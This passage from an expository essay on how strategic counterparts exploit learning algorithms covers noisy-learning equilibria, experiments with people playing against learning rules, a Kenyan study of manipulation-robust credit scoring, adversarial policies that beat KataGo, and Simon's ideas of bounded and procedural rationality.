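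The same team can have several equilibria, so knowing the game, the algorithm and the amount of noise isn't enough to predict how the team will behave. If δ is 0.1 and the two values of θ differ by about 4.2 standard deviations of the noise, there are three equilibria, in which the algorithm separates the states about 33, 92 or 99.6 per cent of the time. The difference in average effort between the states is only 14 per cent as large as in the Nash equilibrium in the first, and 97 per cent as large in the last.

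Between competitors, the error goes the other way. Suppose two firms with no costs choose their output, and the price is a demand level θ minus total output. A firm whose algorithm ignores θ doesn't expect its rival to produce more when demand is high, so it produces too much itself. If both algorithms nearly always group the states, each firm's average output rises by about 1/2 per unit of demand, compared with 1/3 in the Nash equilibrium. Some games of this kind also have equilibria in which one player's algorithm usually separates the states and the other's usually doesn't.

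Noise can even encourage agreement. Spiegler and Waizmann consider two voters who must both approve a reform, each with a private signal that is right two-thirds of the time. In the better of the two symmetric Nash equilibria, a voter with a bad signal approves half the time. In one of their examples with noisy learning, this rises to 59 per cent, because an algorithm that groups good and bad signals together predicts that approval is beneficial on average.

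### The player with the correct model

The last example is closely related to the question of whether a more detailed model is safer. Two players can bet on a state that both know. If both accept, the first player wins 1 from the second in one state and loses 1 in the other. Rational players never gain from this bet, since whoever is about to lose can decline. The first player's algorithm must treat the states separately, which is the correct model. The second player's algorithm can either treat them separately or group them together.

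Each algorithm predicts the other player's position in the bet, and noise can make the prediction negative. Spiegler and Waizmann interpret a negative number as a bet in the opposite direction, so a player whose prediction is negative may accept a bet that is bound to lose. If the errors are greater than 3/4, the first player accepts half the time in either state. The second player accepts three-quarters of the time when the state favours it and a quarter of the time when it doesn't, because grouping the states often cancels its errors. The first player gains an average of 1/8 in its good state and loses an average of 3/8 in its bad one, for an overall average loss of 1/8.

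The correct model loses here because it leaves more noise in every estimate, which is also why fine rules did worse with only five cases at each price. With errors between 1/2 and 3/4, the result reverses. The first player then never accepts in its bad state and gains an average of 1/16. If the algorithms' predictions had to lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities do, nobody would have a reason to accept a losing bet. The example proves that a correct but detailed model can do worse than a flexible one, though it depends on players who take very noisy predictions at face value.

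The table lists the conditions by what the counterpart can do.

| Counterpart | What makes predictions reliable | What happens otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commits to one policy | Finite VC dimension, enough data, and a good rule within reach | The learner settles on a poor rule |
| Picks each case after seeing the record | Finite Littlestone dimension | The opponent can force mistakes without end |
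| Alters its features once the rule is public | A target boundary that some published rule can produce, and training that anticipates the response | Even an unrestricted class misclassifies people |
| Alters features and adapts | Few possible alterations, or a random choice of rule that applicants see before responding | Mistakes multiply, and a majority vote can fail every day |
| Fits its own model to noisy data | Noise that is small for the game in question, and a model that can separate the situations | Cooperation can collapse, or several outcomes are possible |

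## What experiments and deployed systems show

Theorists found the traps and plans in the earlier sections by assuming that the counterpart knows how the learner works. A real counterpart may never notice a weakness, or may decide that exploiting it isn't worth the effort. Several experiments test whether people and programs find such weaknesses, but few were designed to show whether limited capacity is the cause.

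### People playing against learning rules

In *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008), 681 people competed with a computer in a simulated market. Each side ran a firm and chose how much to produce in each of 40 rounds. A unit cost 1 to make, and the price was 109 minus the two firms' total output, but never below zero. In the Nash equilibrium, both firms produce 36 and earn 1,296 a round. A firm that commits to 54 earns 1,458, the Stackelberg value, if its opponent makes the most profitable reply, which is 27.

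The computer followed one of five learning rules. The first played the best reply to the person's last output. The second, fictitious play, replied to all the person's past outputs. An imitator copied whichever firm had earned more in the previous round. A reinforcement learner favoured outputs that had earned high profits before, and a trial-and-error learner changed its output in steps of 4, reversing direction when its profit fell. Random noise made the rules harder to guess. People knew that they faced a fixed algorithm, but not which one. Most played over the internet for a place on a high-score list, and 50 played for money in a laboratory in Bonn.

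On average people produced 48 units and the computers 34, and people earned substantially more than every type of computer except the imitator. Both the working paper and the published version, *Rage against the machines* (Duersch, Kolb and colleagues), conclude that all the rules except imitation can be exploited. But "exploited" here mainly means that the person earned more than the computer, which is easier than beating the Stackelberg value. First-time players on average earned less than the Nash profit of 1,296 against each of the five rules. People who played again earned more than that against best reply and fictitious play.

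A few people did find ways to beat 1,458. One participant, facing the computer that replied to the last output, kept repeating the outputs 108, 70, 54 and 42 with slight variations. Without the noise, the cycle works like this:

| Person produces | Computer produces | Profit per unit | Person's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 108 | 33 | −1 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 38 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 35 | 1,890 |
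| 42 | 27 | 39 | 1,638 |

The participant flooded the market in the first round and took a small loss. The computer predicted another flood and produced nothing, and the participant then earned large profits while the computer gradually raised its output again. The participant averaged 1,520 a round, compared with 1,522 for the best possible cycle, according to Dürsch and colleagues. The participant played this computer three times and left the comment "tricked him".

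Plans this elaborate were rare. A more common tactic was to produce a lot all the time, which pushes a computer that plays best replies towards an output of 27. About 15 per cent of first-time players produced at least 50 in nearly every round. Against the best-reply computer, the share was 19 per cent among first-time players and 32 per cent among repeat players. Some of the highest profits were due to luck. The top player averaged 2,117 a round because a reinforcement learner happened to get stuck at an output of about 10.

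There is better evidence that people were steering the computers on purpose. Dürsch and colleagues simulated a player that was always given the computer's next move, including any noise, but ignored how its own output would affect later moves. Repeat players earned more than this simulated player against three of the five rules: best reply, reinforcement and trial and error. They could not have predicted the next move better than the simulated player did, so unless they were lucky, their extra profit must have come from influencing later moves. However, internet players chose whether to come back, and those who did may have been unusually keen or able.

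The imitator was as hard to beat as the theorem on imitation would suggest, but it and its opponents drove the price down until both earned very little, and some made losses. Fictitious play, which people regularly outearned, eventually earned more than 1,000 a round, the most of any of the computer players. A firm choosing an algorithm for its own profit would therefore have done better with fictitious play, even though people could exploit it.

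People also seem to treat computers more harshly than they treat each other. In a similar experiment with two human players, average output was 9 per cent below the Nash level, whereas against the computers it was 33 per cent above. Part of this excess came from the lack of money at stake. Laboratory players paid according to their profits produced 42 units on average, still 17 per cent above the Nash level, while those paid a flat 10 euros produced 48, about as much as the internet players.

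A player's ability to exploit an opponent's weakness may depend on the player's role in the game. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had 76 people play 100 rounds against fictitious play and 100 against a more sophisticated learner, which also estimates how its own past choices affect what its opponent will do. Each player had two actions. In equilibrium the two roles earn the same, but a player chooses the action with the highest possible payoff two-thirds of the time in the first role and only one-third of the time in the second. A player drawn to big payoffs therefore does well in the first role and badly in the second.

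People in the first role earned more against fictitious play than against the sophisticated learner. People in the second role did no better against one than the other. In a companion experiment, 64 people played each other, and those in the second role chose the tempting action 45 to 48 per cent of the time instead of 33. Only 15 per cent of the second-role players won more points than their opponent. The first role also did better when two copies of the same algorithm played each other. A learner may therefore lose because of its role rather than its algorithm, so an experiment on capacity has to test each learner in both roles.

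### When people are told the rule

Outside the laboratory, exploiting an algorithm can bring in enough money to justify months of work. Lenders in Kenya and elsewhere use phone data to decide who gets a small loan. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) quotes a 2015 Bloomberg report about a man who studied one lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. Once he had worked out the algorithm, he took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

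In their field experiment in Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues measured how ordinary people respond to such a system. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of how they used their phones. In some weeks the app paid them a fixed amount whatever they did. In others it paid them to change one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers used these weeks to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Sending more texts was easy, receiving more calls was harder, and changing the average length of calls was harder still.

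In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use looked like that of a particular group, such as high earners. It scored them with one of two kinds of rule, each a weighted sum of at most three behaviours. The ordinary rule used LASSO, a standard method that assumes people will behave as they did before. The manipulation-aware rule used the estimated costs of changing each behaviour to choose weights that would work well after people had responded. To identify high earners, the ordinary rule added 0.625 shillings for each call made and subtracted 0.395 for each text sent. The manipulation-aware rule kept most of the weight on calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.107, because people can so easily change how many texts they send.

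The experimenters told some participants only what the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the formula and got a calculator that showed what they would earn. The table gives the typical difference between each person's weekly payment and what they should have received given their true characteristics. It combines income, intelligence, marital status and several other traits.

| | Ordinary rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
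| --- | --- | --- |
| Error with no reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Error with rewards, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Error with rewards, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Average payment, formula shown | $3.96 | $3.54 |

Showing people the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23 per cent. The disclosed aware rule's error was only 9 per cent higher than the hidden ordinary rule's. The 51-cent difference between the two disclosed rules is statistically significant when all the traits are combined, but for income alone it is 19 cents and could easily be due to chance. Practice may have affected the results, because the app had earlier paid some participants to change the same behaviours that the rule later scored. In the 2026 online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues leave these people out and get nearly the same result, $4.68 against $4.11.

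When the formula was hidden, people mostly failed to find the weakness. Only 39 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that the rule rewarded, which is worse than guessing. When people saw the formula, 75 per cent of the changes did, although most were too small to measure reliably. People had a week and could win at most ten dollars, whereas the man with the SIM cards had months and a much bigger prize, so the experiment doesn't show that secrecy would protect a lender for long.

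When both rules were disclosed, people earned 42 cents a week more under the ordinary rule than under the aware rule. This difference is only a rough measure of what people gained, because it leaves out their effort and the two rules may have paid different amounts to people who did not change their behavior. The experiment also does not estimate a Stackelberg value for the participants. It is much better evidence of what the learner lost than of exploitation in the strict sense.

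### Strength in ordinary play is no protection

Opponents can also exploit a learner far more capable than the simple ones discussed so far. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. These opponents won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human. Although they are not good at Go, they win by luring KataGo into serious blunders. The method is simple enough for human experts to learn and use against superhuman programs, and they can win with it without a computer's help.

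Go is a zero-sum game, so the Stackelberg value is what each side can guarantee itself. If the players take each colour equally often, that value is an even score, and a win rate of 97 per cent is far above it. The result fits Gilboa and Samet's theorem on fixed machines in zero-sum games. Surprisingly, the player who works out the machine can be much weaker at Go. A program's wins against strong players are evidence about how it plays in the positions those players reach, but an opponent who wants to exploit it will look for other positions.

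The same attack beat other superhuman Go programs without further training against them, so the weakness is not specific to one program. It is also hard to remove, since Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of KataGo trained specifically to resist the attack.

The Go attackers had an advantage over the people in the other experiments, because a program can practise against its target for as long as its owner will pay for the computing. Most people who played the market game had 40 rounds, and few of them found a plan that beat the Stackelberg value. A program that searches for a weakness may easily find one that people rarely find by themselves, and people can then copy the method.

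### Capacity, missing data or the wrong objective

A learner can fail because no rule in its class would work, because its data lacks the cases that matter, or because it chooses its rule using the wrong objective. The remedies are, respectively, a richer class of rules, more data and a different objective. Someone who sees only that the learner lost may not be able to tell which fault was responsible.

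In the market game, missing data can't explain why people outearned the best-reply and fictitious-play computers. Both had the exact formula for profits and all the information about the market except what the person would do next. They went wrong because they assumed that the person would carry on as before. Memory doesn't explain the results well either. The imitator and the best-reply computer both used only the previous round, yet people outearned only the best-reply computer. Fictitious play used the whole record, and people still outearned it. But the experiment didn't test the same learning rule at two levels of capacity, so its results don't show how much capacity alone matters.

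The experiment by Griessinger and colleagues comes closer to such a test, because fictitious play is the special case of their sophisticated learner in which the learner believes its own choices don't influence its opponent. However, the experimenters set the learner's belief about its influence in advance, using averages from human players. Neither machine searched a class of rules for the best one. The experiment again varied the learning rule, and it can't rule out any of the three explanations in general.

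The experiment in Kenya rules out capacity as the cause of the gap between its two rules, since both were weighted sums of at most three behaviours. The obvious explanation is the objective, because only the aware rule was designed to predict well after people had responded. But the aware rule also used data on how people react to payments, which the ordinary rule did not. A smaller difference was that the aware method tried every combination of up to three behaviours, whereas LASSO chose the ordinary rule's behaviours in a single fit.

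A simulation in the same paper helps separate the effect of the learner's objective from the effect of its data. It has three behaviours, one of them very easy to manipulate. The ordinary rule has a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people respond to it. Retraining on the manipulated behaviour lowers the error to about 1,490, but the next round raises it back to about 4,200. After 1,000 rounds, the rule still swings between extremes. A rule of the same form that anticipates the response has an error of about 7.

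The retrained learner had fresh data on manipulated behaviour in every round, and its class contained a far better rule. It failed because it treated the latest behaviour as permanent each time. The better rule also relied on knowing how manipulation costs were distributed, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of that mistake. The example is also deliberately extreme. In simulations based on the Kenyan estimates, retraining came close to the aware rule after about four rounds and then got worse, slightly for income and more seriously for intelligence.

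For Go, missing data may explain the weakness. Two strong players would seldom reach the odd positions that the attack depends on, so a program that learns from strong play might see few of them. But the weakness survived training against the attack, which supplies such positions, so missing data can't fully explain it unless the program needed many more examples. The network may have been unable to represent what it needed, or training may have rewarded it for something slightly different. A win rate, however high, can't distinguish between these possibilities. Doing so would require comparing networks that differ only in size.

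### An experiment that would isolate capacity

None of these experiments changed the learner's capacity while keeping everything else the same. The market with the trap, from the second section, would suit such a test because theory already predicts the results. People or programs would play the seller and be paid according to profit. Of the 100 buyers, 40 would always reply rationally, and the other 60 would use an algorithm with one cut-off in some sessions and two in others.

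Everything else about the algorithm has to stay fixed. It always finds the best rule in its class, weighs each mistake by what it costs, and trains on the same number of days. With 4,000 days of data, a price that comes up on 2.5 per cent of days appears about 100 times, so no learner falls into the trap simply because it has never seen that price. More sessions, in which all hundred buyers reply rationally, would show what sellers can earn when there is no capacity limit to exploit.

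Two other variations would test the rival explanations. In one, the experimenters remove every day with the trap price of 15 from the training record of the one-cut algorithm. In the other, the algorithm sees the full record but counts its mistakes instead of weighing them by cost. These are the profits that the earlier calculations predict:

| The 60 buyers' algorithm | Seller's policy | Seller's expected profit |
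| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies rationally | Best policy against rational buyers | just under 500 |
| One cut-off | Trap at 15 | 623.5 |
| Two cut-offs | Trap at 15, unchanged | 410.5 |
| Two cut-offs | Traps at 15 and 20 | 599 |
| One cut-off, no record of 15 | Trap at 15 | 433 |
| One cut-off, counts mistakes | Trap at 15 | 433 |

The seller must be free to respond to the new algorithm. If the experimenters just replayed the old prices to buyers with two cut-offs, they might wrongly conclude that a second cut-off solves the problem. The experiment in Kenya avoided this mistake by letting people respond to each rule while it was in force, which a test on a fixed set of old cases would not have allowed.

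The last two rows are the same because both algorithms buy at every price, so their purchases can't show which is which. One has never seen the trap, and the other has seen it but treats it as a rare mistake. Restoring the missing days would change only the first algorithm, which would then buy only at 9.8. That is better for the buyer, but it is also what the trap is designed to achieve, so the seller's profit would rise from 433 to 623.5. The experimenters would also have to let sellers search for the best policy against each algorithm, since a trap designed for a learner that weighs its mistakes is unlikely to be the best way to exploit one that counts them.

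Using both people and search programs as sellers would show separately whether a weakness exists and how hard it is to find. If the programs approached 623.5 and people stayed near 500, the capacity limit would be exploitable in principle but fairly safe against human sellers. This could well happen, judging by the market game, where the participant who found the four-round cycle was an exception.

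An easier experiment, letting a large language model bargain with a small one and seeing which gets the better price, would not isolate capacity, because models of different sizes often also differ in their training data and in how their developers trained them to behave. A small model may give way too easily because its training rewarded agreeableness. A fair test would need models that differ only in size, each playing both buyer and seller against the same counterpart. It would also need an estimate of what that counterpart could earn from a rational opponent, because a stronger bargainer can get a better price without exploiting anyone's limits.

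## Whether "boundedly rational" means the same for algorithms and people

An experiment that isolated capacity could show that a seller profits from an algorithm's limits. It could not show whether the algorithm is boundedly rational in the same sense as a shopper, because that depends on what the term means. The term comes from Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organisations and helped to found artificial intelligence. Simon (2008), in *Rationality, bounded*, defines it as rational choice that takes into account the decision maker's limits of knowledge and computational capacity. This definition fits programs as well as people, and Simon applied the idea to both.

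### The right answer and a sensible way to look for it

Simon's 1976 essay *From substantive to procedural rationality* separates two meanings of "rational". Behaviour is substantively rational if it suits the decision maker's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Suppose the task is to find the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. Anyone who eats that diet is substantively rational, even if they found it by luck. Someone who plans carefully but settles on a diet that costs a few cents more is procedurally but not substantively rational.

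For many problems, nobody can compute the right answer. Simon mentions the travelling salesman problem, in which the number of possible routes grows too fast for any computer to check them all, and chess, in which experts seldom consider as many as a hundred lines before they move. He argues that a theory of rationality for such problems has to describe good procedures instead of best answers. He also says that people and computers both work one step at a time and use much the same basic operations, such as copying and comparing symbols, though computers are far faster. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), refers to "the limited computational powers of men and computers".

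When Simon wrote the essay, a good amateur could still beat any chess program. Programs now beat every human player because they search faster and judge positions better, but they still don't compute the best move in every position, so by this standard they are boundedly rational. A learner's strategic opponent may be boundedly rational too, because planning against a learner that uses multiplicative weights can be as hard as the travelling salesman problem. In a large game, the opponent may have to settle for a good plan rather than the best one.

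Simon called one way of settling "satisficing". The decision maker sets an aspiration level, searches until some option meets it, and takes that option. Suppose the one-cut buyers in the market with the trap try rules in turn and keep the first one that gains at least 0.01 a day. If they begin with "buy at every price", which gains 0.02, they stop there, and the seller earns 433 instead of 623.5. They avoid the trap because it is designed for buyers who choose the best rule their limits allow. They may still fall into it later, because aspirations tend to rise when good options are easy to find. Simon thought that in the long run, adjusting aspirations like this might lead to the best choice once the costs of search are included.

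### Procedures that a person or a program could follow

Economists disagree about how much the term "bounded rationality" covers. Gary Becker called any departure from utility maximisation irrational, and Simon pointed out that this would include everything he himself called bounded rationality. Rubinstein (2018), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, thinks a good model of bounded rationality must not only depart from rationality but also spell out a sensible reasoning procedure that has some relation to what people do.

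In one of his examples, from work with Jacob Glazer, the director of a business school wants to admit only candidates with consistent preferences among three options, *a*, *b* and *c*. Candidates say which option they prefer in each pair, and the director announces in advance what conditions the answers must meet. Someone with circular preferences, such as *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, has a reason to lie. Rubinstein supposes that candidates lie by starting from their honest answers, finding a condition that those answers break, and changing the one answer that the condition requires to be different.

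The director can use this procedure to keep out circular candidates. The first condition is that anyone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* must prefer *a* to *c*. The second is that anyone who prefers *a* to both *b* and *c* must prefer *c* to *b*. Two more conditions are the same with *a* and *c* exchanged. A circular candidate who prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* breaks the first condition. Changing the last answer to "*a* over *c*" breaks the second. The honest answers break no other condition, so the candidate gives up. A consistent candidate who ranks the options *a*, *b*, *c* breaks the second condition, but gets in by lying and changing "*b* over *c*" to "*c* over *b*".

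A program that tried all eight possible sets of answers would get in at once, because four of them meet every condition, but one that followed the candidates' procedure would fail exactly as they do. If bounded rationality is a property of the procedure, it makes no difference whether a person or a machine carries the procedure out.

In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a similar idea for machines, called bounded optimality. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths later applied much the same standard to human thought under the name "resource rationality". They explain a mental shortcut by asking whether it makes the best use of limited time and computing power.

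In a game, which program is best depends on whether the environment reacts to the program. If the seller's prices are fixed, the best program with one cut-off fits it to the record. If the seller studies the program before setting prices, the best one may never refit its cut-off, like the buyer that accepts only prices of 2.50 or below.

### A network that behaves as if learning were costly

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, tested whether a model that economists use for people also fits a neural network. The model comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which people decide how much to find out by weighing the benefit of better information against the effort of getting it. The network gives each chest X-ray a score between 0 and 1 for pneumonia. They trained it on 112,120 X-rays, about 1.3 per cent of which are labelled as pneumonia.

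Training tries to reduce a penalty, or loss, which for each image is

$$L_\beta(a,y) = -\beta\, y \log a - (1-\beta)(1-y)\log(1-a).$$

Here *a* is the score, and *y* is 1 if the image shows pneumonia and 0 if it doesn't. Caplin and colleagues trained versions of the network with β set to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. At 0.99, an error on a patient with pneumonia counts 99 times as much as an equally large error on a patient without it.

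They first checked whether the network's scores suited the penalties. If an image has a probability γ of showing pneumonia, the score with the lowest expected loss is

$$a_\beta(\gamma) = \frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\beta-\gamma+2\beta\gamma}.$$

When γ is 1 per cent, the best score is about 0.02 if β is 0.7, and 0.5 if β is 0.99. The actual scores were very close to the formula's values at all three weights, so each version made good use of what it had learned.

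It is harder to say what determines how much a version learns. In the simplest account, the network has a fixed set of possible ways to learn, and training picks the best one for the given loss. The version trained at β = 0.99 should then do best when measured at that β. The table shows the average loss, in hundredths, after adjusting each version's scores to suit the measure.

| Weight used to measure the loss | Version trained at 0.7 | Version trained at 0.9 | Version trained at 0.99 |
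| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

The version trained at 0.7 does best in every row. The differences are small, but they would be very unlikely if the simple account were true (*p* = 0.0014). A hospital that considers a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm would do better to train the network at 0.7 and then adjust its scores.

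The alternative account adds a cost of learning to the loss. If it is right, reassigning the three versions among the three weights cannot lower the total loss, because the total cost of learning stays the same. Swapping the versions trained at 0.7 and 0.9 raises the loss in the first row by 2.548 hundred-thousandths and lowers it in the second by 2.529. The total therefore rises, as the account predicts, but by only 0.019 hundred-thousandths. When Caplin and colleagues resampled their data, the condition that no reassignment lowers the total loss held in 53 per cent of the samples.

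They conclude that the data do not reject the costly-learning account, and add that the test is powerful because any other assignment of the versions would have failed. But there are only six possible assignments, and barring ties exactly one has the lowest total loss. If the weights had no systematic effect on what the network learned, the costly-learning account would still pass about one time in six. The evidence against the simple account is much stronger than the evidence for the costly-learning one, and both come from one network and three weights.

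The "cost" in this account is whatever makes the model fit the network's behaviour, and it need not match running time or electricity. Caplin and colleagues trace it to the programmer's code, which may, for example, train the network for longer if the loss is still falling. So only the network's results resemble those of a person who finds learning costly. That resemblance is enough for an economist who wants to predict what a network will learn from a given loss, but it does not meet Rubinstein's definition, which requires an explicit procedure that the costly-learning model leaves out.

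The finding also complicates the seller's trap, which requires an algorithm that weights each mistake by what it costs the buyer. If very unequal weights also reduce how much the algorithm learns, a seller who knows the weights may still be unable to predict which rule the algorithm will settle on.

### Limits that people choose and limits that they are born with

Economists know that people often fail to act rationally, but Cho and Libgober begin by calling the errors of algorithms "a separate issue" that needs its own study. An experiment that Simon describes supports this separation. People see a random sequence in which 70 per cent of the symbols are X and the rest are O, and they earn a reward for each symbol they predict correctly. Always guessing X would be right 70 per cent of the time. Most people instead look for patterns and guess X about 70 per cent of the time, so they are right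 only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent, of the time. They have the capacity to use the better rule, which is simpler than anything they try. An algorithm that could only choose between "always X" and "always O" would predict more symbols correctly than they do.

Caplin and colleagues suggest that machines may fit the theory of costly learning better than people do. Human beliefs depart strongly and perhaps permanently from Bayes' rule, for instance when people protect their self-image. The researchers can also set a machine's objective, whereas they have to infer a person's. They allow that algorithms may have biases of their own.

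The limits also have different origins. Camerer's *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics* defines behavioural economics as the study of "natural limits" on computation, willpower and self-interest. Griffiths argued in 2020 that human intelligence is shaped by limits of time, computation and communication: people have limited lifespans and one brain each, and can't copy what they know directly into someone else's brain. But an algorithm's designer chooses its hypothesis class and can tell exactly which rules it contains. The designer can also get around the limit by letting the algorithm take a vote among its rules, which a shopper with one cut-off cannot do.

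These differences are real, but only of degree. Simon describes the human mind as programmable, and notes that Bobby Fischer played differently in 1972 from Paul Morphy in 1861 largely because chess players had learned so much in between. Companies also appear to have cut their inventories considerably after adopting formulas for when to reorder. In both cases, people got better results from the same brains by using better procedures, much as boosting gets better results from the same simple rules.

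A designer also can't always see an algorithm's limits. The hypothesis class of a buyer with one cut-off is easy to describe, but Caplin and colleagues had to infer their network's cost of learning from its behaviour, even though they had the code. Researchers who know KataGo's entire program still aren't certain why it loses to much weaker opponents.

Institutions are harder to place on either side. Cho and Libgober call their algorithmic player "boundedly rational" despite the separation they began with. Liu and Miao use the term for a regulator with a few memory states. The memory can be read as belonging to an agency whose procedures someone designed, a person whose habits evolution shaped, or an organisation in which each memory state is a different unit or member of staff. The mathematics is the same in all three cases, but the memory limit is easy to change only in the first and third.

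### Constrained and fully rational learners

Cho and Libgober give two definitions that apply to any learner, whatever it is made of. Let σ be the counterpart's policy, which stays fixed, and let *V*(σ, *h*) be the learner's average payoff from following rule *h* against it. Let *h_t* be the rule that the learner has arrived at by period *t*, and Γ the set of rules that it can end up using. The learner is constrained rational if, for every policy σ and all positive ε and δ, there is a period after which

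$$\Pr\!\left(V(\sigma, h_t) \ge \max_{h \in \Gamma} V(\sigma, h) - \varepsilon\right) \ge 1-\delta.$$

A learner is fully rational if the same holds when Γ contains every possible rule. It therefore comes as close as anyone could to the best payoff against a fixed policy.

The set Γ can be larger than the hypothesis class, as it is for the boosted buyer but not for the one-cut buyer. Both fit rules with one cut-off, but the one-cut buyer must use one of those rules, while the boosted buyer can use any vote among them. The table applies the definitions to these and other learners from earlier sections.

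| Learner | Constrained rational | Fully rational | Result for the counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-cut buyer that weighs mistakes by cost | Yes | No | Can exploit it with a fixed policy |
| One-cut buyer that counts mistakes | No | No | The trap at 15 backfires |
| Boosted buyer, with a finite price list and no ties | Yes | Yes | Stackelberg value at most from a fixed policy |
| Mean-based learner | Yes | Yes | Can exploit it by changing policy |
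| Buyer that always uses a cut-off of 2.50 | Yes | No | Earns 0.50 a day instead of about 5 |

The mean-based learner counts as fully rational because the definition covers only fixed policies. If the counterpart in the three-action game always behaved the same way, the learner would soon find the best action from its running totals. Instead, the counterpart exploits the learner by changing its behaviour halfway through. A learner that is "fully rational" in this sense can therefore still be exploited by a counterpart who adapts.

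The last row shows a weakness in the other definition. A buyer with only one rule is constrained rational whatever the rule is, because Γ contains no other rule to compare it with. This includes the buyer that always pays up to 9 for lots worth 7 on average. Anyone can make a player look constrained rational by describing the set of rules narrowly enough, so the label means something only if there is independent evidence of which rules the player could have used. A simple algorithm's code provides that evidence, but an economist usually has to guess which rules a person could have used.

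### Apparent biases and the cost of choosing a rule

Even with the right set of rules, an observer can mistake a good choice for a bad one. Liu and Miao argue that several habits that look like psychological biases can be the best use of a small memory when an interested party supplies the evidence. Their regulator with five memory states ignores all further evidence after a final decision. It also seems to hesitate just before making that decision. For example, if it moves into a final state only one time in ten, it disregards nine out of ten results that would confirm its view.

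Regulators who follow the same protocol can also disagree about the same evidence. Suppose two regulators use this five-state protocol and see identical trial results, with each result right 70 per cent of the time. They move between the middle states together, but each decides at random whether to enter a final state. One may approve the drug while the other remains undecided and then rejects it after a run of bad results. They would reach opposite decisions in about 14 per cent of cases. If both always entered a final state when a result called for it, they would never disagree, but each would be right less often.

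Liu and Miao do not claim that real voters or officials behave this way for this reason, and they call for experiments. They suggest that such habits may persist despite training or experience, because they are not mistakes. An algorithm that used the same protocol would have the same habits, which weakens the argument that bias separates people from machines.

This account assumes that someone found the best protocol, which may take far more computing power than the regulator has. The same problem arises for a shopper who can't work out the best purchase. She might adopt a simple rule, but finding the best simple rule can be harder than the original problem. She could limit the time she spends comparing rules, but then she has to work out the best limit, and so on. Barton Lipman's 1991 paper *How to Decide How to Decide How to ...* is about this regress. Liu and Miao cite it on the question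 of whether bounded rationality can be treated as a rational choice among decision rules.

Simon encountered the regress in the theory of search. In 1956 he showed that someone selling a house could, in principle, choose the best time to stop looking for buyers by weighing the cost of further search against its expected return. But the seller would have to estimate both, when the situation was already too complicated to work out. A seller with an aspiration level avoids this problem by only having to recognise a good enough offer. Simon thought that adding a cost of computation makes the problem look like optimisation again without explaining how anyone could do the optimising.

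With an algorithm, the regress stops at the code, because a programmer has already decided how to search and when to stop. The programmer can get those decisions wrong, as anyone can. For instance, a programmer who limits the buyers to single thresholds may overlook that the seller will change its prices in response. In that case, the algorithm's limit comes from a limit in the programmer's own reasoning.

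### From "exploitable" to "boundedly rational"

A player isn't necessarily boundedly rational just because an opponent can exploit it. An opponent can exploit a mean-based learner even if the learner has unlimited memory and computing power. Not knowing the opponent's plan isn't enough to make a learner exploitable, since a learner without swap regret doesn't know the plan and still avoids exploitation.

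A player can also have limits without being exploitable. The buyer with a cut-off of 2.50 can't learn, but it keeps most of the gain from each trade. The one-cut buyers in Rubinstein's market are safe if every other buyer also has one cut-off, even though their limit is the same as when the seller exploits them. Whether a limit can be exploited therefore depends partly on the other players.

A narrower inference is valid. Suppose the counterpart keeps to one policy. A fully rational learner would eventually play a best response to it, and by definition the counterpart can't earn more than the Stackelberg value against best responses. If the counterpart does earn more in the long run, the learner is not fully rational. If there is also evidence that the learner is constrained rational, its shortfall must come from the limited set of rules it can use.

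The one-cut buyer meets both conditions. The participant who beat the best-reply computer with a four-round cycle kept changing output, so that result meets neither. KataGo's losses to a fixed opponent prove that it doesn't play optimally, but not that its capacity is too small. The same difficulty arises with people. A shopper who keeps falling for a pricing trick may be unable to follow a better rule, or may never have thought of one, and we can't tell which from her purchases alone.
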